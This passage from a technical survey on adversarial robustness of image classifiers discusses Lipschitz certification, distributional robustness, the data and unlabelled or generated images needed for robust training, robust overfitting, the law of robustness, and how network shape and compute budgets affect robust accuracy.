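Larger networks helped on ImageNet without generated data, and ImageNet has far more images. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz networks. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

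| Network | Parameters | Generated images | l2 radius 36/255 | l2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 / 35.0% | 18.8 / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 / 40.3% | 40.2 / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 / 41.2% | 41.0 / 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues report gains over earlier work of about 3 points at radius 36/255 and 8 points at radius 1. At 36/255, however, BRONet with generated images comes within half a point of a LipNeXt with 23 times as many parameters. The gain at radius 1 is measured against a network 40 times smaller, so it is unclear how much of it comes from the new design rather than from size.

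Their experiments on 400 ImageNet classes isolate the effect of network size better. With the depth fixed at 32 layers, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% at width 1,024 to 30.0% at width 4,096, a gain of 1.6 to 2.0 points for each doubling of the parameters. Deepening a network of width 2,048 helped up to 64 layers but not beyond. Among networks with a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best.

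On an eight-GPU machine, the 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per training epoch, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. LipNeXt is faster partly because it trains reliably in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, while BRONet's frequency-domain convolutions need higher precision.

Errors in the underlying arithmetic can make the certificates wrong. Brau and colleagues warn that low-precision training makes the constant L depend on rounding throughout the computation. They also point out that power iteration, the usual method for estimating a layer's gain, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates L and exaggerates the radius. Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in one published certifier to produce a network for which it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an l2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within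 that radius.

### A ball around the data distribution

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) limits how much the adversary can change the data distribution as a whole. The adversary may choose any distribution P whose Wasserstein distance W(P, P₀) from the data distribution P₀ is at most ρ. This distance is the lowest average cost of moving one distribution's probability until it matches the other's. Here, the cost of moving a point from z₀ to z is half the squared l2 distance between them, or infinite if the move changes the label.

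This adversary can perturb vulnerable examples more than others. With two equally likely images and ρ = 0.5, it can move both by a distance of 1, or leave one unchanged and move the other by 1.41.

Optimising over whole distributions looks harder than attacking one image at a time, but a price on movement splits the problem into separate searches. For a price γ, define the penalised loss

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) \;=\; \sup_z\,\big\{\ell(\theta; z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

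where ℓ is the loss and c the cost of the move. The definition implies that ℓ(θ; z) is at most φ_γ(θ; z₀) + γc(z, z₀) for any move from z₀ to z. Averaging this over the cheapest way of turning P₀ into P gives

$$\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] \;\le\; \mathbb E_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]+\gamma\,W(P,P_0) \;\le\; \mathbb E_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]+\gamma\rho$$

Each penalty weight γ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case average loss, and by duality the lowest of these bounds is exact. Sinha and colleagues fix γ instead of ρ and minimise the average of φ_γ. Training resembles PGD training, except that the attack subtracts a distance penalty from the loss instead of projecting back into a ball.

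### When the inner problem becomes easy

Suppose the loss is smooth in the input, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. (A Lipschitz network's constant instead limits how fast the output changes.) The loss can then curve upwards by at most L in any direction, while the penalty curves downwards by γ. If γ is greater than L, the penalised loss curves downwards everywhere by at least γ − L. It is therefore strongly concave, so it has one maximum, and gradient ascent converges to it quickly from any starting point.

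The one-dimensional loss z²/2 has L = 1 and equals 0.5 at the starting point z₀ = 1. With γ = 2, the adversary maximises z²/2 − (z − 1)². The maximum is at z = 2, where the penalised loss is 2 − 1 = 1. Half the squared distance moved is 0.5, which matches ρ = 0.5, and the bound for that ρ is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, equal to the loss at z = 2. With γ = 5, the adversary moves only to z = 1.25. With γ below 1, the penalised loss grows without limit.

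The example also shows why the guarantee applies only to small perturbations. In general, the length of the adversary's best move is at most the gradient norm at the starting point, divided by γ − L, so raising γ to make the problem easy also shortens the moves.

ReLU networks fail the smoothness condition because the gradient jumps at each kink. With loss max(0, z), z₀ = −0.1 and γ = 2, the gradient at z₀ is zero, so gradient ascent stays there and returns 0. The true maximum is 0.15, at z = 0.4. Raising γ does not remove the problem, because the objective still has two local maxima when the starting point is closer to the kink. Sinha and colleagues proved that the penalised inner problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and recommended smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the ReLU's kink with a curve.

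### The guarantee and its limits

For smooth losses and γ above L, stochastic gradient descent converges to a stationary point of the penalised objective at the usual rate for nonconvex training. Sinha and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, the worst-case average loss on the true distribution is at most

$$\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\text{an error term}$$

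for n training examples, with the error term shrinking roughly as 1/√n. They acknowledge that this term, which grows with the number of parameters, may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots.

A bound on the test set avoids the error term. The average of γρ + φ_γ over test images also bounds the average loss when every image can move within an l2 ball of radius √(2ρ), which corresponds to a transport cost of up to ρ. This doesn't certify any single image, but it does limit the error rate. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, or 0.69, so an average worst-case loss of 0.07 would mean that an adversary can cause at most about 10% error.

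Sinha and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, a reinforcement-learning task and MNIST, where they used a small convolutional network with ELUs. The penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the guarantee did not strictly cover the rest. Clean accuracy was at least 99%, and the network resisted small PGD attacks better than networks trained with FGSM or PGD, but it did worse under large perturbations. For large perturbations, γ has to fall below L, and the method becomes another heuristic attack.

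Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training, although the paper's abstract describes the computational overhead as small. The method's advantage is a guarantee that the inner search succeeds if γ exceeds L. That condition is likely to become more restrictive in deeper networks, because large gains in successive layers can multiply L just as they multiply the Lipschitz constant.

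## How much data robust training needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it classified the attacked training images almost perfectly. Its accuracy was about 87% on clean test images but only 47% on attacked ones. On MNIST, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was small. They suspected that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough for ordinary classification but too few for robust classification.

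### Two Gaussian clouds

Schmidt and colleagues proved that such a gap exists in a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), and the adversary can move each coordinate by up to ε, where ε is at most 1/4.

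The learner averages the products of label and input over n training examples to get a weight vector w, then classifies new inputs by the sign of w·x. One example is enough for a clean error below 1% with high probability. For a robust error below 1%, it is enough to have

$$n \;\ge\; c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

for some constant c, unless ε is so small that one example suffices for robustness too.

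After a single example, each coordinate of w is mostly noise. In the dot product w·x, the signal still adds up to d, while the noise terms have random signs and largely cancel, leaving about σ²√d. As with any linear classifier, the adversary lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. This norm is a sum of absolute values, so the noise in it does not cancel, and for large σ the margin falls by about 0.8εσd. Averaging n examples divides this reduction by √n, so it is smaller than the signal d once n exceeds roughly 0.64ε²σ², which grows in proportion to ε²√d.

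The table works this out for ε = 0.25, with every coordinate of θ equal to 1 and σ equal to half of d^(1/4).

| Coordinates | σ | Training examples | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.006% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 4 | below 0.001% | 0.04% |
| 100 million | 50 | 1 | 0.003% | 100% |
| 100 million | 50 | 100 | below 0.001% | 75% |
| 100 million | 50 | 400 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

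Multiplying the dimension by 10,000 leaves the clean problem as easy as before but raises the number of examples needed for robustness about a hundredfold.

The other half of the argument is that no learning method can do much better. Suppose θ is random, with independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The learner's best estimate of θ from n training examples has coordinates of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)). If every coordinate of this estimate is smaller than ε, the adversary can subtract the estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Given the training data, the two classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.

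The largest of d Gaussian coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times the typical size, so the attack works for n up to about ε²σ²/(2 ln d). This limit matches the upper bound except for the logarithmic factor. In the example with 100 million coordinates, any method trained on only four examples has an average robust error of at least 48%. A larger network or a better training algorithm cannot reduce the error below this bound, because the adversary's perturbation does not depend on the classifier.

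### How much depends on the data distribution

The result does not hold for every distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are each +1 or −1 and match their class's pattern only slightly more often than chance. A perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change a coordinate's sign, so rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes the attack. With rounding, one training example is enough for robust accuracy as well. Linear classifiers without rounding still need many more.

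MNIST is close to this case, since most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds, the network needed far fewer training images to become robust. Thresholds made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

The gap can also be much larger than √d. Prach and Lampert constructed a problem in which the last coordinate is a tiny multiple of the label and the others are +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the last coordinate is always right on clean data, but an adversary can set that coordinate to zero. The other coordinates also determine the label, through an arbitrary lookup table, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. But a learner can learn each table entry only by seeing it in the training data. With 23 coordinates, the table has about 4.2 million entries. A training set of 50,000 examples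 covers at most 1.2% of them, which keeps average robust accuracy below 51%.

Prach and Lampert found a milder version of this problem in CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network can rely on faint patterns that a robust one cannot use. They split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. The last 2,560 hold only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on these alone reached 85% test accuracy. When they kept only these and the first 16 components, an ordinary network's accuracy fell only from 94% to 86%, while the certified accuracy of a 1-Lipschitz network fell from 62% to 35%.

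### Unlabelled data

Training a network to give the same answer throughout a small region, as with the TRADES penalty, does not require the correct label. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used this idea to close the gap in the Gaussian model. They trained an ordinary classifier on the few labelled examples, used it to label many unlabelled ones, and recomputed the average from those.

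In the 100-million-coordinate example, a classifier trained on one labelled example has a clean error of 0.003%. It would almost certainly label 400 new examples correctly, and averaging them would give a robust classifier. Carmon and colleagues proved that this method works even when the first classifier makes many more mistakes. The wrong labels shrink the average but leave it pointing in the right direction, and the noise fades as the number of examples grows. Their guarantee requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the corresponding guarantee requires labelled ones, though neither constant may be tight.

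The unlabelled examples also have to be relevant. If only a fraction α of them belong to either class, training needs 1/α times as many relevant examples, and therefore 1/α² times as many examples in total. If half the collection is irrelevant, it has to be four times as large.

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web-scraped collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. A classifier picked the images most like each of the ten classes, and an ordinary network labelled them. TRADES training on the enlarged dataset reached 62.5% accuracy under the study's strongest PGD attack, compared with 55.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. With 100,000 extra images the robustness gain was about half as large, although Carmon and colleagues caution that tuning problems make the trend hard to judge. Ordinary training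 on the same 550,000 images gave 96.4% clean accuracy and no robustness.

In one experiment on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with 531,000 additional labelled images, machine-made labels for the additional images worked almost as well as the true ones. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the additional images, 86.0% with machine-made labels and 86.4% with true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, where unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) also concludes that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning in a Gaussian model can be almost as easy as ordinary learning.

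### Can more data do harm?

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, proved that additional training data can worsen a robustly trained classifier's loss on clean test data, rather than its robustness.

In a Gaussian model with a linear loss and a limit on the size of each weight, more training data can improve the robust loss while making the clean loss worse. For a single coordinate with mean μ, robust training gives the weight its maximum size if the training average exceeds ε in absolute value, and sets it to zero otherwise. If μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 1.5, the average of 4 training examples exceeds 1.5 by chance in 31% of cases, and the resulting positive weight helps on clean data. With 100 examples this happens in only 0.6% of cases, so the classifier nearly always ignores the coordinate. Ignoring it improves the robust loss, because the adversary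 can reverse the average signal, but worsens the clean loss.

Min and colleagues also report that when ε is slightly below μ, the clean loss falls, rises and falls again as data accumulates. This pattern is hard to reconcile with their definition of the classifier. Whenever ε is below μ, each additional example makes the correct weight more likely and the opposite weight less likely, so the clean loss should fall steadily.

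Their experiments cover simple models such as support vector machines and linear regression. In Carmon and colleagues' image experiments, extra data improved both clean and robust accuracy.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test data, or at least do not get worse, when they train for longer than necessary. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained networks do get worse, which they named robust overfitting. Soon after the first cut in the learning rate, the robust error on test images reaches its minimum and starts to rise, while the robust error on training images continues to fall.

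The table compares the lowest robust test error during training with the average over the last five epochs, under PGD attacks in the l-infinity norm.

| Dataset | ε | Lowest error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the saved version of the network that was most robust on held-out images. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this. The version of an 18-layer residual network they chose this way had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the version that did best on the test set itself.

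Early stopping also accounts for much of the apparent progress from plain PGD training to TRADES. The published TRADES result, a robust error of 43.4%, came from a network saved before training ended. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% on the same architecture and under the same attack.

Rice and colleagues then tried other standard remedies for overfitting on the 18-layer network, tuning each one.

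| Remedy | Lowest error | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| l1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| l2 penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (hiding a random patch of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 unlabelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

None of the methods tested had a lower final error than early stopping. Only adding unlabelled images clearly reduced the lowest error reached during training, and this still required early stopping because the error fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch. Wider networks also had lower robust error, but their final versions were still worse than their best ones.

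*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) later reported that data augmentation significantly improves robustness when combined with averaging the model's weights over the course of training.

### From scraped images to generated ones

The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset is no longer available because it contained offensive images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced the scraped images with images from generators trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. An ordinary classifier labelled the generated images, and each training batch mixed them with real ones.

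A generator can help even when it is trained only on the original training set. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, such a generator could not overcome the lower bound, because the bound covers every procedure that starts from the same n examples, including one that trains a generator first. The gains on CIFAR-10 therefore suggest that standard adversarial training was not using all the information in the 50,000 images. Gowal and colleagues argue that generated images fill in parts of the data distribution that crops, flips and blends of the originals do not reach.

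The usual measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It passes real and generated images through Inception, a pretrained classifier, and records the internal features that the classifier computes for each image. It then compares the mean m and covariance matrix C of the features for real images (r) and generated ones (g):

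$$\mathrm{FID} \;=\; \|m_r-m_g\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(C_r+C_g-2(C_rC_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower is better. But FID compares only these summary statistics, so a generator that merely copied its training images could still get an excellent score.

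Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with a million images from each of five generators. When trained without generated images, the network had a robust accuracy of 54.4% at ε = 8/255.

| Generator | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to the pixels of each class | 117.6 | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 58.2% |
| DDPM (a diffusion model) | 3.2 | 60.7% |

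Even the Gaussian's coloured blurs helped by about a point. FID predicts most of the ranking but reverses the top two. Gowal and colleagues looked for each generated image's nearest neighbour in Inception's feature space. For DDPM, these neighbours were split more evenly among training images, test images and other generated images, while StyleGAN2 showed slight signs of memorising its training set. The differences were small, and they warn that the distance measure is crude.

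In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) switched to EDM, a newer diffusion model with an FID of 1.97. The next table compares the training data used for one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, with a further attack added in some rows.

| Extra training images | Robust accuracy |
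|---|---|
| None | 57.1% |
| Scraped from the web | 65.9% |
| 1 million from DDPM | 63.6% |
| 100 million from DDPM | 66.1% |
| 1 million from EDM | 65.5% |
| 5 million from EDM | 67.9% |
| 50 million from EDM | 70.7% |

Image quality accounts for at most part of the improvement. An earlier method that used a million DDPM images and the same architecture, batch size and number of epochs reached 63.7%, 1.8 points below EDM. Wang and colleagues also specified the class of each image before EDM generated it, whereas Gowal and colleagues had to predict the labels afterwards. Wang and colleagues then kept only the fifth of their images that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

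Training on 50 million images instead of 1 million also used five times as many epochs and twice the batch size. Training on 1 million images used each one about 14 times, while training on 50 million used each one fewer than twice. This lower repetition may be why Wang and colleagues found that EDM's images eliminated robust overfitting.

Generated images help more when the generator was trained on more real ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, adding a million images from an EDM diffusion model trained only on that dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%, while adding a million from one trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues gained less than a percentage point from DDPM images, using a ResNet-152 at ε = 4/255.

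### What each doubling of the data adds

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of dataset size on certified accuracy by training 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They trained on smaller subsets for proportionally more epochs, so every run used the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255. A convolutional network and a fully connected one performed almost equally well, although convolutions greatly help in ordinary image classification.

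The gain from each doubling of the training data cannot stay constant indefinitely. On CIFAR-100 the curve was nearly flat for the smallest subsets, where the networks did little better than guessing, and on MNIST it levelled off near the top. Prach and Lampert describe the shape as a sigmoid (S-curve).

Extra computation on a fixed dataset helped much less, and its benefit shrank with every doubling of the number of epochs. Further epochs add little once a network fits its training data closely, and a fully connected network already reached almost perfect certified accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images even at a radius of 1, far larger than the 36/255 used for testing.

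When Prach and Lampert added up to a million of Wang and colleagues' generated images, certified accuracy kept rising, but the gains eventually diminished. The fixed size of the networks and the quality of the generated images may have limited the gains. Earlier work with a more carefully designed network and a million generated images had reached 78.1%. The model that filtered those images had been trained on 940 million images, so the result drew on more outside data than the million generated images.

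To explain the steady gain per doubling, Prach and Lampert consider a classifier that gives each test image the label of its nearest training image. The nth training image has about a 1/n chance of being the nearest one to a given test image, and adding up these chances gives a total that grows with the logarithm of n. They also assume that the typical distance to the nearest training image shrinks as

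$$r \;\propto\; n^{-1/d^*}$$

where d* is the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways in which images can vary. Fitting this to CIFAR-10 gave d* of about 28. Each doubling of the data then brings the nearest image only 2.4% closer, and halving the distance takes 2²⁸, or about 270 million, times as many images.

By this formula, bringing the nearest image to an l2 distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images. This estimate holds only if a relationship fitted to at most 50,000 images continues over another 26 orders of magnitude. It also applies only to a classifier that compares raw pixels with stored examples. Neural networks can learn patterns that many images share, and they have reached 78.1% certified accuracy with about a million images.

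## Choosing network size and dividing the compute budget

Adding parameters and adding training images both increase the compute needed for adversarial training, so a fixed budget requires a trade-off between them. Experiments on CIFAR-10 give a usable rule for this trade-off, at least for WideResNets. They also show that robustness grows slowly with compute, regardless of how the compute is divided between the two.

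### Why small networks fail under strong attacks

A robust classifier often needs a more complicated boundary than one that only has to classify clean inputs correctly. Suppose two positive examples lie at (0, 1) and (4, 1) in the plane, and one negative example lies at (2, 0). A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates them. But if an adversary can move each coordinate by up to 0.8, no straight line classifies every perturbed example correctly. The adversary can move the positive examples down to (0, 0.2) and (4, 0.2), and any line with both on its positive side also has their midpoint, (2, 0.2), on that side. The adversary can move the negative example to that same point. A classifier that answers "positive" when the horizontal coordinate is more than 1 away from 2 is correct under every allowed perturbation, but it needs two ReLUs to compute that distance.

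Mądry and colleagues tested how network size affects robustness. Their smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, and they kept doubling all three numbers. Small networks could learn to classify clean images accurately, but after training on PGD attacks at ε = 0.3 they gave the same answer for every input. Attacks can't change a constant answer, and it is right for about a tenth of the digits, so training can produce one when a network is too small to be both accurate and stable.

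Bubeck and Sellke (2021), reading from the published chart, report in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that accuracy under attack jumps from roughly 10% to 90% when networks reach about 200,000 parameters, and reaches about 95% at 3 million. Mądry and colleagues also found that larger networks fitted the attacked training images better on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Increasing network size is a much weaker defence without adversarial training. In the same experiments, larger networks trained only on clean images resisted one-step attacks better. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports a similar trend for gradient-based attacks, but no real gain under the stronger Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which finds perturbations by solving a separate optimisation problem.

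### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke proved that a network needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. Let the n training inputs have d dimensions, on a scale where two typical inputs are about a distance of 1 apart, and let the labels lie between −1 and 1. The labels are noisy, so even the best possible prediction from the input has a mean squared error of σ². Suppose a network f with p parameters gets its training error down to s below σ², which it can do only by fitting some of the noise. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of the order of

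$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{s}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. About n parameters are enough to fit n labels at all, but the Lipschitz constant then grows like √d. Keeping it at a fixed level in any dimension takes about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, that is the difference between 50,000 parameters and 154 million.

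The proof counts how many different functions a network can represent. It assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost every input. Such a function can hardly match labels that jump at random between −1 and 1. For one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance of matching n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent only about exp(p) noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about

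$$\exp\!\left(p-\frac{nd}{L^2}\right)$$

which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to data without this property. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) finds the same rate, with different constants, for several other settings, including dependent samples.

The law concerns how smoothly a network fits its training data, and a smooth fit does not guarantee robustness on new images. Bubeck and Sellke's construction shows this by placing a smooth bump at each training input, with the label as its height, and adding the bumps together. The sum fits every noisy label smoothly, and about nd parameters are enough because storing the centres and heights takes n(d + 1) numbers. But the function returns 0 at any input that is not close to a training example, so it is useless for classifying new inputs. Schmidt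 and colleagues' lower bounds on the number of training examples also still apply, however many parameters the network has.

The law rules out smooth fits for small networks, but it does not guarantee that training a large network will find one. It also does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise, which Bubeck and Sellke connect with the success of early stopping against robust overfitting.

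The law is too loose to determine how large a network should be. *Four Extensions* restates the 2021 theorem with a factor of 1/512 in the lower bound. With as many parameters as examples and d = 3,072, √d is about 55, but the proven lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most about 0.11, even before the logarithmic factors.

Bubeck and Sellke offered a speculative estimate for ImageNet. They replaced the number of pixels with the intrinsic dimension of the data, which they took to be about a hundred times smaller. With 14 million images, robust networks would then need 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the 0.1 to 1 billion in networks of the time. But they also cite an estimate of only about 40 for ImageNet's dimension, which would give 560 million parameters, a size networks had already reached. They argue for a larger dimension because tightly clustered data behave as though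 they had more dimensions, but the parameter estimate still depends almost entirely on which dimension is used.

### Width, depth and the shape of the network

Widening a network changes its best training settings as well as its capacity. Wu, Chen and colleagues (*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, 2020) trained 34-layer WideResNets of different widths with TRADES, which adds β times a stability penalty to the clean loss. They measured the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and the share whose predicted class the attack fails to change, whether or not that prediction is correct. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if it is in both groups. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack.

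| Width factor | Clean accuracy, β = 6 | Stable, β = 6 | Robust, β = 6 | Best β | Robust at best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 9 | 48.0% |
| 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 12 | 55.6% |
| 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 18 | 56.4% |

With β fixed at 6, increasing the width from 5 to 10 did not improve robust accuracy, because the wider network was slightly more accurate but less stable. When β was tuned for each width, the widest network was the most robust. Tuning β on a small network and reusing it on a large one therefore reduces the benefit of the extra width.

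The effect is smaller under other attacks. Even at β = 6, the width-10 network beat the width-5 network by up to 0.9 points under three of the four attacks Wu and colleagues tried. Raising β to 18 on the widest network added 2.1 points under PGD, but only about half a point under the CW attack.

Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the loss of stability. For very wide networks that stay close to their initial weights, they prove that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order √(mH), where m is the width and H the depth. This is an upper bound, so it does not show that the gradient grows with width. Their measurements of larger gradients in wider networks during training are better evidence.

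Tuning β separately for a wide network takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues instead tuned it on a very narrow network and recorded the ratio of the clean loss to the penalty at the end of training. They then adjusted β automatically while training the wide network to keep the same ratio. For width 10, this took 50 GPU-hours and reached the same accuracy as trying six values of β, which took 192.

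*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared width with depth by adversarially training more than 1,200 residual networks. A WideResNet has three stages, which are groups of residual blocks that process the image at successively lower resolutions. Huang and colleagues trained all 343 combinations of seven depths per stage and all 512 combinations of eight widths. Adding blocks or channels did not reliably make a network more robust. How they were distributed across the stages mattered more, and the best networks had relatively shallow, narrow last stages.

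For the same amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones. Robustness peaked when the ratio of the number of blocks to the sum of the three stages' width factors was 7 to 3. WideResNet-28-10 has 12 blocks, and its width factors add up to 30. The recommended network with about the same computation has 35 blocks and width factors that add up to 15.

The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack after training without extra data. The RobustResNets combine the new proportions with a redesigned block.

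| Network | Parameters | Billions of operations per forward pass | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 5.2 | 51.7% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 38.8 | 52.8% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 5.1 | 54.4% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 million | 39.4 | 56.3% |

Using about 7.5 times as much computation added only 1.1 points for the WideResNets and 1.9 for the RobustResNets. The redesign added 2.8 points at the smaller size, and the new proportions alone, with standard blocks, added about 2 points.

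Other studies also support making the last stage smaller. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that narrowing the last stage can improve robustness, while narrowing earlier stages harms it. *RobArch* (2023) reports that a much shallower last stage also helps networks with four stages, the usual number for ImageNet. *Robust Principles* (2023) proposes proportions for any number of stages and tests them on ImageNet as well as CIFAR. But Bartoldson and colleagues report that applying that paper's design to the best CIFAR-10 network of the time, which was trained on 50 million generated images, raised robust accuracy only from 70.69% to 71.07%. When networks are trained on interval bounds, extra width helps more than extra depth.

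### What extra compute buys when data are limited

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how robust accuracy grows with training compute. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, which took more than 10,000 GPU-hours. The networks were WideResNets with 36 to 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the number of epochs and whether training included a million generated images. Total compute, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), varied by a factor of about a hundred. Debenedetti and colleagues divided this range into 19 bins, took the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each and fitted the formula

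$$\text{accuracy} \;=\; C\cdot \mathrm{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

With this exponent, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about 5 million times the compute. That estimate is sensitive to rounding, since an exponent of 0.014 also rounds to 0.01 and would reduce it to about 60,000 times. Debenedetti and colleagues note that accuracy grows much faster with compute in ordinary training, though they rely on earlier studies for this comparison.

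The fit probably understates what compute can achieve. No run used more than a million generated images, so the extra compute went into larger networks, more attack steps and repeated passes over the same data. Debenedetti and colleagues found that network size mattered more when training included generated images.

They also could not reproduce a published result. Their version of a WideResNet-70-16 trained on generated images reached 59.92% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 63.58% in the original paper, and they suspect the recipe is sensitive to small details. The true exponent would be about twice their estimate if only the largest runs fell short by this much, but close to their estimate if all runs did.

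### A scaling law with separate terms for network and data

Bartoldson and colleagues increased the amount of data along with network size. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters, using TRADES and a 10-step attack. The training images came from seven sources, made by varying the generator and the number of steps it took to produce each image. The sources' FID ranged from 1.65 (best) to 35.5 (worst). Datasets from four of the sources had 5 to 100 million images, and those from the other three had 5 to 30 million. Networks saw nearly every image only once.

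The scaling law predicts the TRADES loss on attacked test images from the number of parameters N and the number of training images D:

$$L \;=\; \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

Here α and β are fitted exponents, and this β is unrelated to the TRADES weight. The first term is the loss that a larger network could remove, and the second is the loss that more images could remove. E' is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Image quality enters through

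$$B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

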